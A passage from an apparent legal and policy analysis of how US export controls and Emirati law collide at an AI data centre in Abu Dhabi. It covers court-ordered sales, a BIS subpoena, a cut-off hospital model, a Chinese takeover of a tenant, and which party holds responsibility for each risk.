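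No conflict arises while the racks stay sealed in place, because nobody new is using them. The conflict starts when the court hands the racks to a buyer, because BIS treats a change of end user as an in-country transfer. That transfer needs a licence unless the buyer is an approved recipient, such as Microsoft or an Emirati ministry. The Emirati court isn't bound by American licensing rules and may order the sale without one.

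The American operator then faces legal risk from both governments. If its engineers dismantle and reset the servers for an unlicensed buyer, BIS could fine the company up to twice the servers' value, or about $330 million. If they lock the door, the police may arrest them. The safest course is to tell the court in writing about the licence requirement, inform BIS, and leave the court's own contractors to move the racks.

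The developer doesn't owe the bank anything, so it can ask the court to exclude the weights from the sale and to have the disks erased. It shouldn't erase them itself after learning of the order, because the court might treat that as interference with seized property. If the disks are encrypted, the buyer can't read them.

The most likely result is a delay followed by a sale to an approved buyer. The bank wants its money, and an unlicensed buyer would pay less because American suppliers refuse to repair the servers. Until the sale, the idle racks lose about $16 million a month in revenue, based on the estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues for a site of this size.

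### Washington asks for customers' names

BIS suspects that a Dubai trading company that rents 1,000 of the campus's chips is a front for a Chinese firm. It sends the operator's American head office a subpoena for the names, owners and payment records of every customer with more than 200 chips. Emirati criminal law makes it a crime for people to disclose secrets they learned through their work unless the person concerned consents. The penalty is at least a year in prison, a fine of at least 20,000 dirhams ($5,400), or both.

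Someone at the head office can probably copy the records from the billing system in an afternoon. The Emirati authorities can't prevent that, but they can prosecute the operator's local managers afterwards.

If the operator refuses, BIS can ask an American court to enforce the subpoena. The operator can't use the CLOUD Act's challenge procedure, because BIS wants identities rather than content and the UAE has no CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. The court would therefore weigh the two countries' interests under the doctrine of comity. The importance of the records and the specificity of the request favour BIS. The operator's case is helped by the records' origin in Abu Dhabi and by the fact that BIS could ask the Emirati government for them instead. A judge would probably give most weight to the American interest in keeping advanced chips from prohibited users.

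In 2019, a US federal appeals court upheld fines against three Chinese banks that had not given American prosecutors records about a suspected North Korean front company. The banks said that Chinese law allowed disclosure only through the two governments' legal assistance treaty. Each bank faced a fine of $50,000 a day until it complied, or about $18 million a year, which a big cloud company could afford. But a judge can raise the fine, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can make future chip deliveries difficult.

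The operator will therefore most likely hand over the names. It can reduce the legal risk by putting a consent clause in its contracts, since the Emirati offence doesn't apply to a disclosure the customer has agreed to. The clause wouldn't help under the French blocking statute, because that law protects the interests of the French state, which a customer can't waive. The operator can also leave out the details of individual users, as BMW did, and ask the Emirati government for permission, as the Swiss company in *Rogers* asked the Swiss government.

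None of this works well if a customer is an Emirati intelligence agency. Its identity may be a state secret, and the two governments would have to settle the matter between themselves.

Such requests are likely to become more common. Since November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has expected data centres to investigate who owns their customers, so more of them will have that information on file. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that better engineering alone can't remove the tension between monitoring computing power and protecting customers' privacy. A chip might be able to report how much computing a customer does without revealing the customer's data, but BIS would still want to know who the customer is.

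### A hospital loses its model

Emirati hospitals use the developer's model, which runs on the campus, to summarise patient records. The Commerce Secretary sends the developer a letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, and the Emirati health authority orders the developer and the operator to keep the service running.

The developer can carry out the American order from California by refusing to renew the decryption keys. If the keys last 12 hours, every copy of the weights on the campus is unusable by the next day. The operator can't obey the health authority's order to keep the model running, because it has no keys. The host state can't run the model either, unless it negotiated for its own copy of the weights.

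A developer that disobeys the American order could face large fines, and its managers could go to prison. Disobeying the Emirati order risks damages, exclusion from public contracts and perhaps the arrest of a local manager. A company whose offices, staff and most valuable assets are in the United States will obey the American order. The operator then has a decent defence in an Emirati court, because it is unable to keep the model running and not just forbidden to do so by another country's law.

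A host state is more likely to get its way when the foreign law doesn't directly bind the company. In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, and Microsoft cut off its email and other services. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days, before the court had ruled. Microsoft could give way easily because its own government hadn't ordered it to stop, whereas the developer in Abu Dhabi would be under such an order.

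The hospitals might get the model back through negotiation between the governments, but not quickly. In June 2026, a hospital in Abu Dhabi that relied on Fable 5 would have been without it for nearly three weeks.

The campus would fare much better if BIS withdrew its permission for the chips instead. BIS can revoke a licence without notice, but the installed chips would keep running, and the hospitals could switch to an open-weight model even if the American operator had to leave. Loading one takes minutes if the campus has a copy, but checking that it summarises patient records safely could take weeks, so a hospital would be wise to test the model before needing it.

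### A Chinese company buys a tenant

A games studio in Singapore rents 1,000 GB300 chips on the campus under a contract that runs until 2029. In March 2027 a company headquartered in Shenzhen buys the studio. The same people keep running the same programs on the same racks, but the studio now has a Chinese ultimate parent and five times the computing power that § 744.24 of the EAR allows without a licence.

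The studio would probably lose if it argued that nobody has transferred anything, because BIS requires a licence when a data centre "starts providing" a significant volume to a company with a Chinese ultimate parent, and the operator does that on the day the sale closes. The 90-day period for existing services doesn't help, because the studio became Chinese-owned too late.

The operator can comply remotely by cutting the studio's allocation to 200 chips, which is exactly the threshold. An Emirati court could order the operator to restore the other 800 and fine its local subsidiary until it did. But the court's officers couldn't easily provide the service themselves, because they would need the operator's software and accounts.

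The contract determines whether American law excuses the operator. Suppose it names English law and doesn't mention export controls. English courts generally excuse a company when performance is illegal where it has to perform, which here is Abu Dhabi. In 1986 President Reagan froze Libyan assets held by American banks, including their foreign branches. A Libyan state bank sued Bankers Trust in London, and the English court ordered Bankers Trust to pay about $292 million because it owed the money in London. The US Treasury then licensed the payment, so Bankers Trust could obey the court without breaking American law.

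A well-drafted contract clause can change the result. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal allowed Cynergy Bank to withhold interest from a lender whose owner was under American sanctions, because the loan contract excused non-payment needed to comply with mandatory law. A hosting contract can go further by requiring the tenant to give advance notice of a change of owner and letting the operator suspend the service until BIS grants a licence.

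Without such a clause, the operator will probably still cut off the 800 chips and accept the claim for damages. The studio would save about $4.6 million a month in rent, so its basic loss would be the extra cost of renting elsewhere. Every other data centre with advanced American chips needs the same licence, so the studio may not find a replacement, and it would then claim lost profits too. But BIS could fine the operator over $100 million if it counted the full value of the servers, and might restrict future deliveries to the operator.

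The Chinese parent may also bring in a third legal system. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese companies sue anyone who carries out discriminatory foreign measures against them. An operator can largely ignore such a claim unless it has business in China, such as offices in Shanghai.

The studio's best hope is to get a licence, because BIS reviews these applications case by case and a games studio is a fairly harmless tenant. The studio and the operator should apply together before the sale closes, since the review can take 90 days. The studio's prospects would be worse if it wanted to buy its own chips for the campus, because in January BIS published a presumption in the Federal Register that it will refuse licences to send chips to companies with a Chinese parent, even those outside China.

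### Who can deal with which risk

Most risks on the campus never produce conflicting orders. More often, the party with a legal duty to prevent a harm is not the one able to prevent it. Richardson and colleagues similarly argue that whether a government's claim of jurisdiction gives it control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements.

| Risk | Main layer | Who has the legal duty | Who has the practical means | Does anyone have both? |
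|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip diversion | Export licence | Owner and operator | Owner and operator on the site, host customs at the border | Yes, but the owner may be the smuggler |
| Remote use by barred companies | Export licence | Owner, operator or anyone else who makes the transfer | Operator | Yes, the operator, if it knows who owns its customers |
| Theft of weights | Developer's control | Developer under EU law, operator under its contract | Developer for the keys, operator for the building and network | **Nobody** for the whole site |
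| Seizure | Host state's power | Host state, which must follow its own law and compensate foreign owners | Host state | Yes, but the host state is the one seizing the site |
| Sudden loss of service | Developer's control | Developer and operator, under their contracts | Developer for the model, operator for the chips, host state for the power | **Nobody**, if Washington orders the shutdown |
| Armed attack | Host state's power | Host state, which owes reasonable care | Host state's forces, but only in part | **Nobody** |
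| Dangerous use of a model | Developer's control | Developer under some laws, user under criminal law | Developer, while it controls the weights | The developer at first, but **nobody** once the weights are public |
| Abuse of workers | Employment law | The direct employer | The employer, the client that pays for the work, and host-state inspectors | Yes, but the employer may be the abuser |

Chip diversion looks well covered, because the owner must keep the chips on the campus and is able to do so. But if the owner sells them, BIS depends on host-state customs officers, who need a local law to enforce, such as Malaysia's permit rule.

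There is a similar gap when workers are abused. A labour supplier that keeps its workers' wages won't report itself. Its client could withhold payment until the supplier pays its workers, but usually has no legal duty to step in. The host state's inspectors have the clearest authority to act, so abuse is much more likely to continue at sites they don't visit.

A developer can be legally responsible for protecting its model's weights from theft in a data centre that another company controls. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models on the European market to give adequate cybersecurity protection to the model and its "physical infrastructure". A developer that sells its model in Paris could therefore have to secure servers in Abu Dhabi, where another company hires the guards. It can pay for better protection through its lease, but the lease can't oblige the host government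 to stay out. The European Commission can fine the developer, but it can't send inspectors into the server hall without Emirati consent.

Responsibility for a sudden loss of service is divided differently. The developer promises its customers a working model and can normally provide one, but an American order makes that illegal, and the host state can't supply the keys. Only the hospitals are left to prepare a substitute, and they may have no legal duty to do so.

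The host state has a duty to defend a data centre against armed attack and some means of doing so, but they may not be enough. Brookings points out that no agreement with a host government can guarantee a data centre's physical safety, because the attacker isn't a party to it. An American promise to help defend the Gulf sites would strengthen their defence, but it would also commit the US military to protecting private companies' servers.

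Dangerous use of a model is the hardest risk to assign once the weights have left the developer's control, because the new users can remove its safeguards. That leaves the operators of the data centres those users rent as the companies that could notice dangerous use, but they generally have no duty to check what their customers run, and many have promised not to.
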